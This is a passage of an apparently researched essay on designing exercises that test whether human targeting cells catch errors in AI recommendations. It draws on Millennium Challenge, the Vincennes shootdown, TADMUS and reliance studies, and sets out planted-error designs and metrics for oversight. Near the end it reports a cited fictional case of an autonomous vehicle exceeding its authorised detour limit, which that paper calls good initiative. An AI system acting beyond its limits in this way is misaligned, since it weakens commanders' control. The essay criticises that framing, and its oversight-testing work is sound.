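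Before the exercise, the designers agree on how to score it, including whether a doubt the analyst voices counts as a catch if nobody responds. Millennium Challenge shows why they should do this early. According to Van Riper, controllers set the number of ships lost by working out the fewest ships the American side needed to continue.

The controllers give the cell the answers it would get in a real operation, without hints. If the cell approves the strike, it happens, and reports of dead drillers arrive. If the cell does something nobody anticipated, such as asking a patrol to look at the vehicle, the controllers use rules written in advance to work out what the patrol finds.

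An exercise can't show whether a system works if participants get help from outside it. In Millennium Challenge, controllers directly gave the American staff the information for a special operations raid. According to Van Riper, they later constructed a connection between the raid and the intelligence database it was supposed to demonstrate.

Afterwards, observers review the cell's decisions with its members and ask what each person knew at the time. They reveal the planted errors only after recording the answers, since people who know that the vehicle was a drilling rig may remember doubts they did not have at the time.

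### Five kinds of planted error

Each kind of planted error tests a different check, so an exercise that used only mislabelled vehicles would mostly test the analyst. The classification below is illustrative and applies to the example cell.

| Planted error | What the cell receives | What could expose it | Who is best placed to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | A drilling rig labelled as a rocket launcher | The video | Analyst |
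| Stale data | A six-hour-old message presented as current | The time in the source record | Analyst, or the legal adviser by asking |
| Overstated confidence | "93 per cent" on footage too blurred to support it | The footage and the model's past results in poor visibility | Analyst |
| Option silently left out | Three ways to strike, but no option to keep watching | The schedule of available drones | Targeting officer or commander |
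| Instruction beyond the sender's authority | A liaison officer's message in the task list telling the cell to skip legal review | The written list of who may approve what | Legal adviser or commander |

The unauthorised instruction is the most direct test of the chain of command. Even if the vehicle is a genuine rocket launcher and the strike is lawful, the cell fails if it obeys someone with no authority to give the order.

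Most recommendations in the exercise should be correct, and a few of the correct ones should look doubtful. Otherwise a cell could get a perfect score by rejecting every recommendation, or every one that looks doubtful.

The missing option is the hardest error to plant and perhaps the most important. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that AI can decide a matter before it reaches the commander by determining which options the commander sees. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the commander sees only one target because the software has already filtered out the others. Teaching commanders to be sceptical of recommendations does little good if they have nothing to compare them with.

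Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system watching a hotel's cameras missed a role-player who left by a side door in a simple disguise, and gave that camera's feed a lower priority. An analyst found the person only by rewinding the footage after another sensor suggested that they had left. Talbert does not treat this one anecdote as proof, but it does show that people can recover a missing option when another source points to it.

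Talbert says the Patriot shootdowns were not triage traps because the crews could see evidence against the software's classification and gave it too little weight. The British summary supports this only in part. It doesn't mention the crew that shot down the Tornado ignoring any contrary evidence, and it stresses how little of the surrounding airspace they could see. But they lacked that information because communications were poor, not because software had filtered it out.

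Staff officers have always filtered what commanders see, but a commander can ask an officer what they left out and why, while software may keep no list of what it discarded. To test for the trap, designers need a list of what the software discarded and must leave a clue to the missing option elsewhere. In the example, the targeting officer's schedule shows that a drone could watch the vehicle for another hour, so someone could ask why the software did not suggest waiting.

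Talbert also proposes safeguards that an exercise could test. Software could hide its confidence figure until the analyst has recorded a judgement, and a commander could be required to give a one-sentence reason for each strike. Talbert reports no trial of either and warns that people under pressure may reduce them to a ritual.

### A plan for the example cell

Simply comparing exercises with and without AI can leave out the decisions that matter most. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* describes a November 2025 wargame in which two groups of 16 officers used an AI agent to work out the results of moves. They completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups without the agent completed no more than two. The officers corrected the agent several times, for example when it underestimated enemy missile attacks. This is evidence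 that the AI made the work faster and that officers could overrule it. But the article describes no planted errors, so nobody could count the mistakes that the officers missed.

The following plan is an illustration, and no source proposes it. It uses four cells of four people each, recorded video and a copy of the software with no connection to real operations. Because it needs no ships or aircraft, staff can reset it in minutes and have less reason to steer the result.

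Each cell completes four sessions of two hours and considers 24 possible targets in each. That is 12 an hour instead of 60, so that a cell without AI can keep up. In the AI sessions, the software labels and ranks the targets. In the others, the staff do this themselves from the same video and messages. The decision window is either 30 minutes or eight. Four scenarios, A to D, rotate as follows:

| Cell | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
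|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI, 30 min: A | AI, 8 min: B | No AI, 30 min: C | No AI, 8 min: D |
| 2 | AI, 8 min: C | AI, 30 min: D | No AI, 8 min: A | No AI, 30 min: B |
| 3 | No AI, 30 min: D | No AI, 8 min: C | AI, 30 min: B | AI, 8 min: A |
| 4 | No AI, 8 min: B | No AI, 30 min: A | AI, 8 min: D | AI, 30 min: C |

Every cell works once under each combination of tools and time and never sees the same scenario twice. Every scenario appears once under each combination, and every combination appears once in each session. This prevents differences in scenario difficulty, cell skill or fatigue in the final session from being mistaken for an effect of the AI.

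Each session contains three traps that can arise with or without AI: a vehicle that resembles a launcher, an old message and an unauthorised instruction. The AI sessions add one error that only the software can make, either overstated confidence or a missing option. Evaluators score these extra errors separately because the sessions without AI have no equivalent. Every session also includes two valid targets that look doubtful.

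The link to higher command fails for one hour of each session, and controllers vary which hour. During both that hour and an hour when the link works, the commander faces a possible strike that would cause more civilian harm than they may approve alone. They can ask for permission when the link works, but when it fails they must choose between holding back, finding another option and exceeding their authority.

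| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| AI against no AI, with the same window | How the software changes the number of wrong strikes approved |
| 30 minutes against eight, with the same tools | The effect of having less time |
| The effect of less time with AI against its effect without AI | Whether haste does more damage when the cell has AI |
| Link working against link lost | Whether the commander stays within their authority when nobody above can answer |
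| One cell's total against another's | Differences between the people and how they work together |

A hypothetical example shows why the third comparison matters. Each combination of tools and time contains 12 of the shared traps, three for each of the four cells. Suppose that with 30 minutes, the cells avoid 10 traps with AI and nine without it. With eight minutes, they avoid five with AI and eight without it. The shorter window means they avoid five fewer traps with AI but only one fewer without it, so combining AI with haste accounts for four additional failures. A test that used only the long window would have made the AI look slightly safer. With numbers this small, the difference could easily arise by chance, so a real test would need more cells or more sessions.

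In a fifth session, a separate team plays the opponent and uses a fixed stock of vehicles, decoys and radios as it likes. It might park a launcher beside a clinic or disguise a truck so that the software mislabels it. The cell has AI and eight minutes for each decision. The session is meant to find failures that the designers did not think of. It can't isolate a single cause, because every cell will face a different problem. If controllers overrule the opponent, they record why and which conclusions this weakens, as Van Riper did in 2002.

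### Repetition, suspicion and trust

Free play is hard to repeat. Even in the controlled sessions, a cell that spends six minutes on the drilling rig has less time for the next target than a cell that approves the rig immediately. Evaluators can limit the problem by comparing responses to the same event instead of final outcomes, and by restarting every cell from the same position each hour. Kernan favoured simulation because staff can stop it, reset it and run it again. One session of free play can prove that a failure is possible, but evaluators need many sessions to estimate how often it happens. War on the Rocks recommends making any major wargame part of a programme lasting at least a year.

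Participants may also expect tricks. In the plan's AI sessions, four of the 24 recommendations are wrong, whereas software that is right 95 per cent of the time would get about one wrong. People who know they are in a test probably also look harder for errors than they would on an ordinary night shift. Organisers can reduce the effect by mixing in sessions without errors or by planting a few errors during routine training, but they cannot remove it. A cell that catches every error in the exercise might therefore still miss some in normal work, but one that misses errors even while looking for them has a serious problem.

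Planted errors may also damage trust in the software. ARLIS considers too little trust just as harmful as too much. It cites AI tools for planning air operations that never entered regular use, reportedly in part because operators did not understand or trust the tools' plans. Organisers should therefore tell participants afterwards which errors they planted and how often the real software makes similar ones.

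Trust in the organisers may be harder to restore. According to Zenko, Joint Forces Command had promised Van Riper after an earlier exercise that Millennium Challenge would be honest free play. When he concluded that it was not, he sent colleagues his criticisms, which soon reached the press. Organisers should tell members of the example cell beforehand that some outputs may be false and who will see their results. The warning will make members more suspicious, but without it they could reasonably wonder whether the real software's next strange recommendation is another test.

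## How can time pressure and stress be made realistic?

The plan for the example cell shortens the decision window from 30 minutes to eight but leaves out other pressures of war. Members of a real cell may have several jobs to do at once, may have slept badly for days and may fear what will happen if they choose wrongly. Evaluators often group these pressures together as "stress", and then can't tell whether a cell failed because it was rushed and needs fewer recommendations an hour, or because it was tired and needs shorter shifts.

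### The USS Vincennes

All four pressures affected the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, on 3 July 1988. The ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai carrying about 290 people. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the last seven minutes from the ship's recordings. The investigators could not examine evidence held by Iran, such as the flight recorder, but information from a second American ship, the USS Sides, supported the recordings.

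The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell from desks in the control room. Meanwhile, the airliner took off towards the ship from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. A supervisor checking the airliner's identification signal left the equipment pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The equipment probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, and the supervisor reported a possible F-14 fighter.

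| Time (GMT) | Ship's tracking data | Control room |
|---|---|---|
| 6:47 | 47 nautical miles away, sending an ordinary air-traffic code | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 6:50 | 34 miles away at 6,160 feet | The supervisor reports a possible F-14; the gun jams |
| 6:51 | 29 miles away at 7,000 feet | An officer says it may be a commercial aircraft; the captain raises a hand to acknowledge this |
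| 6:52 | 20 miles away at 10,000 feet | The captain decides not to fire yet |
| 6:53 | 14 miles away at 12,000 feet | The captain's air-defence adviser hears repeated reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 6:54 | 10 miles away at 12,950 feet | The ship fires two missiles |

The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time on the gunboats and relied on his adviser for information about the aircraft. The adviser could have checked its altitude on his console, but he accepted shouted reports from the tactical information coordinator, who was junior to him and whose own screen showed the aircraft climbing.

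A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that fatigue and stress had led the coordinator to fit the data to a belief that the aircraft was a fighter. The investigators also considered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator had confused altitude with range, which really was falling.

The chain of command had also changed informally. The officer formally coordinating the ship's air defence was inexperienced, and the information coordinator, who thought this officer was a weak leader, had begun to take over. On the Sides, the captain judged the aircraft harmless. Two of his crew had identified it as a civilian flight and said they had reported this, but the officer they named did not remember hearing it. The published timeline includes no message telling the Vincennes of their judgement.

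The official investigation does not support the claim by Kahn and colleagues that the ship's combat system, Aegis, identified the aircraft correctly. Aegis correctly recorded the altitude and the air-traffic code, but people supplied the labels. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the system "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. The error therefore lay mainly in what people told one another, which a test of one operator and one screen would miss.

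General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, issued the adviser a letter of censure for failing to check the reports. Crowe replied that a captain and his senior staff have to rely on their subordinates in battle, and the defence secretary had the letter withdrawn. As a remedy for the future, Crist proposed measuring people's performance in simulated battles with peak workloads.

### Creating and measuring four pressures

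A short decision window is the easiest pressure to create. Exercise staff set a time after which a strike is no longer possible, for instance because the vehicle drives off, and record how long the cell takes. If the example cell spends four minutes on each target whether it has eight minutes or 30, the shorter window has put little pressure on it. Evaluators should also record which checks the cell skips under the shorter window, such as opening the source record of an intercepted message. A time limit raises few ethical problems because it harms nobody, but it can't reproduce the danger that a real launcher will fire before the cell decides.

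Staff leave the window at eight minutes but give participants many tasks at once. For example, a patrol calls for help, headquarters asks for a report and a second vehicle appears. Evaluators can measure spare attention by asking participants to press a button whenever a light comes on, because overloaded people usually respond more slowly. They can also use the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. Staff can safely overload people in a simulation, but not while those people are controlling real aircraft or weapons.

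Fatigue is not among the index's six ratings, so evaluators need to measure it separately. Asking people how tired they are isn't enough, because they can underestimate it. Evaluators could also run similar scenarios at the beginning and end of a night shift, record sleep, and give everyone a short reaction-time test beforehand. Keeping people awake for days is hard to justify, and even one missed night makes the drive home dangerous. A safer method is to use the fatigue that a planned field exercise already produces, with medical supervision and a limit on hours.

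Fear of consequences is the hardest kind of stress to reproduce. Staff can announce that a senior officer will question the commander afterwards, or send the cell reports of casualties. They need to include the consequences of holding fire as well as those of firing wrongly. The Vincennes investigators listed the memory of the USS Stark, an American ship that Iraq had attacked by mistake the year before, among the influences on the captain. If staff penalised only wrongful strikes, they would push the example cell towards rejecting everything.

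Heart rate can show whether people are aroused, but it also rises when they walk, talk or enjoy a contest. Evaluators should compare it with each person's resting rate and ask what the person was worried about. Even a rate raised by stress doesn't prove that decisions got worse. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) explain in *From 911 to Hospital* that acute stress can improve attention when people feel able to meet a demand and damage memory when they feel unable to.

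No ethical test can threaten participants' careers over a practice mistake or make them believe that they have killed someone. Consent is also difficult when participants are used to obeying orders. Organisers should let people withdraw without their superiors learning why.

Evaluators need recordings of screens, voices and key presses, even if every participant fills in a questionnaire, because memories of what happened under pressure can be wrong. Several of the Vincennes crew remembered the airliner at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired. It actually reached that height while falling, 33 seconds after a missile hit it. The crew's error also reached the public when Crowe at first said the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

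### Tactical Decision Making Under Stress

After the attacks involving the Stark and the Vincennes, the US Navy started the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme. It studied how teams in a ship's control room make decisions and how training or better displays could help them. Two Naval Postgraduate School theses analyse one of its main experiments: *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) and *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams* (Sperry, 1995).

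The experiment involved 59 military officers and one civilian, in 12 teams of five. Each team had a tactical action officer, who made the decisions, and four subordinates, who tracked ships, aircraft and electronic signals. Networked computers reproduced their screens, and role-players voiced the battle group's commander, a helicopter crew and airline pilots.

The scenarios were set in the Persian Gulf and lasted 25 to 30 minutes. The first 11 minutes were fairly quiet, then the workload rose over the next six minutes and stayed high. The high-stress versions contained more ships and aircraft and made their intentions harder to judge.

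Each team completed one high-stress and one low-stress scenario before training, and one of each afterwards. Four teams received no extra training. Four learned to recognise signs of stress and adjust how they shared work and information. The other four received the same training, and each team's leader also summarised the situation every three minutes so that everyone would understand it the same way.

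The researchers used the Task Load Index, confidence questionnaires and trained observers who rated teamwork and performance from one to seven. Two psychologists also sorted messages into requests, information transfers and acknowledgements, so the researchers could calculate the ratio of transfers to requests. A rising ratio suggests that people know what their colleagues need without being asked.

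To make these measures reliable, the psychologists practised for about 16 hours, until their classifications agreed 85 per cent of the time. Agreement between observers at each site was 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

Green, who documented the six teams in Monterey, found that training significantly changed how well teams performed but found no conclusive effect of stress. Sperry compared the four best of the 12 teams with the three worst and found that high stress reduced teamwork, communication and coordination.

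Both results can be right, because a team may communicate less well and still get through a scenario. But Green's result could also mean that there were too few teams to detect an effect, or that the high-stress scenarios were not stressful enough. Evaluators therefore need to check separately that the teams felt the pressure. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether a cell that performs equally well in both conditions is resilient or never felt rushed.

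Sperry's best teams had better teamwork and more confidence in their leaders than the worst teams, but they also reported heavier workloads, possibly because they noticed more problems and tried to deal with them. A low workload score may therefore mean that a cell is coping easily or that it has stopped checking. However, the same observers rated both performance and teamwork, so a good impression of one could have raised the score for the other.

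Research on paramedics suggests a similar division. Hou and colleagues describe a simulated heart emergency in which high stress left well-practised checklist actions intact but impaired communication and memory of the case. An evaluator who checked only whether the example cell had completed its checklist might miss problems with communication and memory.

The TADMUS experiment mainly tested the pressure of many simultaneous tasks. The researchers varied workload and ambiguity together, so they could not separate the effects of the two. They did not tell teams the consequences of their decisions, which kept one scenario from influencing the next but removed a source of fear. They also left out the commanding officer, so teams did not have to persuade a captain who was busy dealing with gunboats.

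A later plan, described in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999), included the captain again. It would compare eight six-person teams that had both training and new decision-support displays with eight that had neither. A camera would record the tactical action officer's eye movements and pupil size 250 times a second to estimate mental effort. The researchers had struggled to get raters to agree on how well teams made decisions, so they redesigned the scoring form and retrained the raters.

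*Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision Efficiency* proposes combining individual workload and team performance in one measure. This could help distinguish a cell that catches errors easily from one that catches the same number at the limit of its ability. The combined measure is most useful alongside the separate scores, since a cell could appear efficient only because its members made little effort.

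### Does haste make people rely on AI?

The effect of time pressure depends partly on whether people see the AI's advice before or after forming their own view. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises three earlier experiments that differed in when people saw the advice.

Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction at the start, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues asked people to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those with more time were more likely to abandon their first answer and accept the advice. Less time therefore increased reliance on AI in the first experiment and reduced it in the second. In both, people in a hurry tended to keep whatever answer came first.

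Swaroop and colleagues compared advice given before a decision, advice given after it, and a mixture that sometimes included no advice. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first answered faster than the others, with similar accuracy.

These findings complicate Talbert's proposal to hide the software's confidence figure until the analyst has recorded a judgement. Hiding the figure might stop the analyst from copying the software, but a rushed analyst could then stick to their own mistake. It could also use up time the rest of the cell needs. Evaluators should therefore test the safeguard in both the eight-minute and 30-minute windows.

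Researchers also disagree about whether people benefit from more time after the advice appears. Hou and colleagues conclude from other studies that extra time helps people evaluate advice and makes them less likely to follow it blindly, whereas Cao's participants accepted more advice when they had longer. Both could happen if extra time helps people recognise good advice as well as bad. An overall acceptance rate combines good and bad advice, so evaluators need to record separately how often people accept correct and incorrect recommendations.

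None of the participants in the three earlier experiments were experts in their tasks, which included counting objects and predicting students' performance. Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 medical providers from six health organisations. Each had limited time to decide whether patients in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They worked with no AI, with an AI summary of the patient's information, or with the summary and a recommendation.

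Providers were more likely to decide correctly with the summary and recommendation than without AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions, and the difference between the two kinds of AI support was not significant either. Neither kind slowed decisions.

This is encouraging evidence that experts in a hurry can benefit from imperfect advice. But everyone worked under a time limit, so the experiment does not show how much the limit changed their reliance on AI. The providers also worked alone, whereas in the example cell the analyst passes accepted recommendations to the targeting officer as advice, and a wrong one may look more convincing at each step.

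### A time budget for checking

Simple arithmetic can show that a workload leaves too little time before anyone runs an exercise. At 60 recommendations an hour, one officer has a minute for each. If a real check takes three minutes, the officer can check at most 20 an hour, and only by working without a break. The largest share that the officer can check is

share checked = 60 ÷ (*r* × *t*)

where *r* is the number of recommendations an hour and *t* is the number of minutes a check takes. If the answer is more than one, the officer has time to check everything. Here it is 60 ÷ (60 × 3), or one third.

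Suppose again that the software is right 95 per cent of the time, so three of the 60 recommendations are wrong. An officer who picks 20 at random and checks them perfectly will catch one error on average. If the officer then approves the other 40, two wrong recommendations will get through, but if the officer rejects them, the cell will lose 38 correct ones. More training cannot solve this unless it makes checks faster or helps the officer choose which items to check.

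The order of work matters too. Suppose that a recommendation arrives every minute, each takes three minutes to handle, and each has the drilling rig's eight-minute window. An officer who takes them in order finishes the first three in time. The fourth arrives at minute 3 and is finished at minute 12, one minute too late, and every later one waits longer. The officer has to start skipping items, so an evaluator should ask who has the authority to decide which ones to skip.

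Adding two officers would allow a three-minute check of every item, but only if the three officers divide the list. If all three check the same items in turn, the rate stays at 20 an hour. The commander could still become the next bottleneck, with one minute for each item the officers pass on.

### Tempo in Iran and Gaza

Records from recent wars can help evaluators choose a realistic rate of targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. That averages about 14 an hour, day and night, compared with about 42 an hour on the first day.

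The table below shows what these rates would mean if one cell had to review everything. The last row is an hourly rate based on one source's figure of 20 seconds to review a target with Israel's Lavender system.

| Test condition | Items an hour | Time for each, with one reviewer | Reviewers needed for three-minute checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 38 days in Iran | 14 | About 4 minutes | 1 |
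| First day in Iran | 42 | About 86 seconds | 3 |
| Example cell | 60 | 1 minute | 3 |
| Reported Lavender review time | 180 | 20 seconds | 9 |

The Iranian figures are only a starting point. They count strikes across the whole force, and many cells may have shared the work. They also leave out recommendations that people rejected, which took time to review. But staff may have checked many of the first day's targets before the war began. An evaluator needs to know how many recommendations each cell received and how much checking those recommendations still needed.

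Speed can also increase the number of rounds a cell faces. Klare reports that Maven can review damage assessments after an attack and produce a new target list within minutes. An exercise that uses one fixed list would leave this out, so once the example cell has cleared its first targets, controllers could send it a revised list based on what it struck.

Review times for Lavender remain in dispute. Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports of reviews lasting seconds and point instead to the confidence levels that commanders accepted, but they do so only in a footnote and say the controversy is beyond the scope of their paper. The source who described 20-second reviews gives more direct evidence of what one person did, though one account can't show how common such short reviews were. The Israeli military's rule that analysts must examine each target independently doesn't establish how long they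 spent.

The two explanations are partly compatible because a confidence threshold can affect review time. In a hypothetical case, a commander lowers the threshold, and the list grows from 20 names an hour to 180. A single analyst clearing the list then has 20 seconds for each name instead of three minutes, although nobody ordered a shorter review. A test that varied only the analyst's deadline would not show the commander's part in creating it.

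Evaluators can use the 20-second figure without deciding who is right. They could run separate sessions at 14, 42, 60 and 180 recommendations an hour, the last being one every 20 seconds, and record the rate at which members of the cell start skipping checks. They could also let the commander set the confidence threshold and see whether the commander raises it when the analyst falls behind. They could then repeat the slowest rate after a week of night shifts, since a cell that can check 14 targets an hour when rested may not manage it on day 38 of a war.

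## What should evaluators count, and what would count as passing?

An exercise at a realistic tempo gives evaluators recordings of hundreds of decisions. The easiest figure to calculate is the approval rate, the share of recommendations that the cell accepted. The override rate is the share it rejected. Neither rate shows whether the cell accepted and rejected the right recommendations.

### Four outcomes of advice

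A recommendation is either right or wrong, and the cell either follows it or rejects it.

| | Cell follows the advice | Cell rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct reliance: the cell strikes a real rocket launcher | Under-reliance: the cell lets a real launcher go |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance: the cell strikes the drilling rig | Correct override: the cell spares the drilling rig |

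Automation bias leads people to rely on AI too much, and algorithm aversion leads them to rely on it too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured whether people could tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Researchers used so many different metrics that their results are hard to compare, and 20 of the studies tested novices. Evaluators can make comparison easier by publishing all four counts (correct advice accepted or rejected, and incorrect advice accepted or rejected), so that readers can calculate whichever metric they prefer.

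An approval rate counts approvals of correct and incorrect advice together. In a hypothetical example, two cells each review 1,000 recommendations and approve 98 per cent. Cell A's software is right 98 per cent of the time, and the cell rejects only the mistakes. Cell B's software is right 90 per cent of the time, and the cell rejects one recommendation in 50 roughly at random.

| Outcome | Cell A | Cell B |
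|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 980 | 882 |
| Right advice rejected | 0 | 18 |
| Wrong advice followed | 0 | 98 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 20 | 2 |
| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |

During a real operation, nobody knows which recommendations are wrong, so evaluators see only the last row. They can solve this by planting errors, because they know the true answer to each one. If they insert 50 into each cell's list, cell A should stop nearly all of them and cell B about one. Richard and colleagues also recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it. Cell A could point to an old message or a blurred picture, while cell B would struggle to explain most of its rejections.

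The four counts can still mislead about the cause of an error. An analyst who would have mistaken the drilling rig for a rocket launcher unaided did not rely on the software, even though the strike counts as over-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) addresses this by recording a person's own answer before they see the advice. If that answer was correct and the advice was wrong, switching is over-reliance and keeping it is "correct self-reliance". Cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start are left out, because nobody can tell whether the advice influenced the person.

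Where there is no time to ask the analyst first, evaluators can use a method from *Beyond AI advice* (2026) and compare people who have AI advice with a control group who do not. Suppose ten analysts see the drilling rig without software, and three call it a launcher. Another ten see it with the software's wrong label, "launcher", and eight call it a launcher. Seven analysts in the first group did not call it a launcher, so about seven in the second group could have been swayed by the label. Five more analysts got it wrong with the label than without it, so the estimated rate of accepting the wrong advice is five out of seven, or 71 per cent. The plan for the example cell includes sessions without AI that could supply this comparison, although four cells are too few to give a reliable figure for any one target.

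### Good judgement or general suspicion?

A cell can catch more errors simply by rejecting more recommendations. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates skill from suspicion. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to tests of people who check AI-assisted work. The calculation needs the hit rate *H*, the share of errors that people catch, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of correct items that they wrongly change. Sensitivity, the ability to tell right from wrong, is

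*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, for example, and 90 per cent becomes about 1.28. The criterion, which reflects how much evidence people demand before they object, is

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A negative value of *c* means that people object readily. Two hypothetical cells show the difference:

| | Errors caught | Correct advice rejected | *d′* | *c* |
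|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell C | 9 of 12 | 10 of 100 | 1.96 | 0.30 |
| Cell D | 11 of 12 | 40 of 100 | 1.64 | −0.56 |

Cell D catches more planted errors but is worse at telling right advice from wrong. It rejects so much correct advice that in a war it would let four in ten real launchers go. With only 12 planted errors, the difference in sensitivity could easily be due to chance. The formula also fails for a perfect score, because *z* of 100 per cent is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of errors, so 12 out of 12 becomes 12.5 out of 13.

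*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that measures of accuracy and agreement can hide a change in how much evidence people demand. Evaluators could check for this by calculating both figures for sessions with and without AI.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows that evaluators who count only how often people follow correct advice can mistake more reliance for better judgement. In the experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined one assessment based on photographs with another based on the car's specifications. The combined advice was right 75 per cent of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed. When participants could see that the assessments agreed, they followed both correct and incorrect advice more often. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions.

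The drilling rig example could mislead in the same way, because the video label and the intercepted message appear to confirm each other. Agreement between real intelligence sources may be better evidence than it was in the experiment, where the researchers deliberately made it uninformative. But evaluators should still plant some errors in which the sources agree.

How suspicious a cell ought to be depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. In simplified form, the threshold in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* is

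threshold = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a wrongful rejection ÷ cost of a missed error)

To justify rejecting advice, evidence must be a certain number of times more likely if the advice is wrong than if it is right. This threshold rises in proportion to the ratio of right to wrong recommendations. That ratio is 19 for software that is right 95 per cent of the time, but five in the planned AI sessions, which have 20 right recommendations and four wrong ones. A cell that adapts to the exercise should therefore object to advice on evidence about a quarter as strong as it would require in a real operation. Even with equal skill, it would catch a smaller share of errors in the real operation.

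The second ratio, how many escaped launchers are as bad as one strike on civilians, is a moral and military judgement. Evaluators have no special authority to make that judgement, so whoever decides whether to field the system should set the ratio before the test.

### Following a doubt up the chain

The four outcomes treat the cell as one decision-maker. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates monitoring, which includes detecting a problem, from intervention, which requires the opportunity, ability and resources to stop it. In a command cell, different people can be responsible for each. For example, the legal adviser might discover that the message is six hours old, but only someone else can stop the strike.

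Evaluators can follow each planted error through the cell and record how far any doubt travelled. In this hypothetical example, two cells each stop six of 12 wrongful strikes:

| Stage | Cell E | Cell F |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody noticed the error | 6 | 11 |
| That person said so | 6 | 10 |
| The doubt reached someone who could stop the strike | 6 | 8 |
| It arrived within the decision window | 6 | 6 |
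| The strike stopped | 6 | 6 |

Cell E needs help spotting errors, perhaps through training or a slower flow of recommendations. Cell F already spots nearly all of them and needs a quicker way to report doubts. An evaluator who recorded only the last row would probably recommend the same fix for both.

Noticing is the hardest stage to measure because people can notice something and keep quiet. A screen recording can show that the analyst opened the message's source record, and an interview can establish what the analyst thought of it. Evaluators should treat silent doubts as weaker evidence than spoken ones. They should also record each member's catches as a share of the errors that reached that member. If the targeting officer catches most errors when working alone but almost none after the analyst has approved them, the officer is probably deferring to the analyst.

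Timing starts when the evidence appears on somebody's screen and stops when the doubt reaches a person who can act on it. An average of these times can mislead because it leaves out doubts that never arrive. If three doubts arrive after one, two and three minutes and three others never arrive, the average is two minutes even though half the doubts were lost. Reporting the share of all doubts that had arrived by each minute of the window is better, with lost doubts counted as not having arrived.

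Evaluators also need to count actions that exceed the authority of whoever takes them, including well-meant ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* classifies refusing or cancelling something that breaks no written rule as a false alarm, and recommends taking the concern to whoever has the authority to decide. This approach suits the legal adviser, who has no veto and should score well for telling the commander about the old message even if the commander goes ahead. It would not penalise anyone for refusing an order that breaks the law of war, since that law is a written rule.

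Acting beyond a limit can look like good initiative. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) gives a fictional example in which a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a self-driving vehicle. The vehicle must notify the commander if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent, the vehicle's message fails to get through, and the vehicle carries on. The commander approves the detour afterwards. The paper presents this as mission command working well, because the vehicle served the commander's purpose when it could not reach the commander.

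The same reasoning could excuse the commander in the example cell for authorising a strike above their limit while the link was down, or almost anything else that turned out well. Evaluators should record whether the person exceeded a limit, whether they tried to ask first, and whether they reported it promptly. They should also record any later approval, but it should not erase the breach. Evaluators can use these counts to find where the chain failed without assigning each person a numerical share of responsibility.

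### How many planted errors are enough?

A perfect score on a short test proves less than it seems to. If a cell misses a share *m* of errors and each trial is independent, its chance of catching all *n* planted errors is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the miss rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Planted errors, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
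|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A cell that catches all 12 errors could still be missing about one error in five. A cell that misses one in ten has a 28 per cent chance of catching all 12. Bringing the upper bound on the miss rate below 5 per cent takes about 60 catches without a miss, or about 93 trials if the cell misses one.

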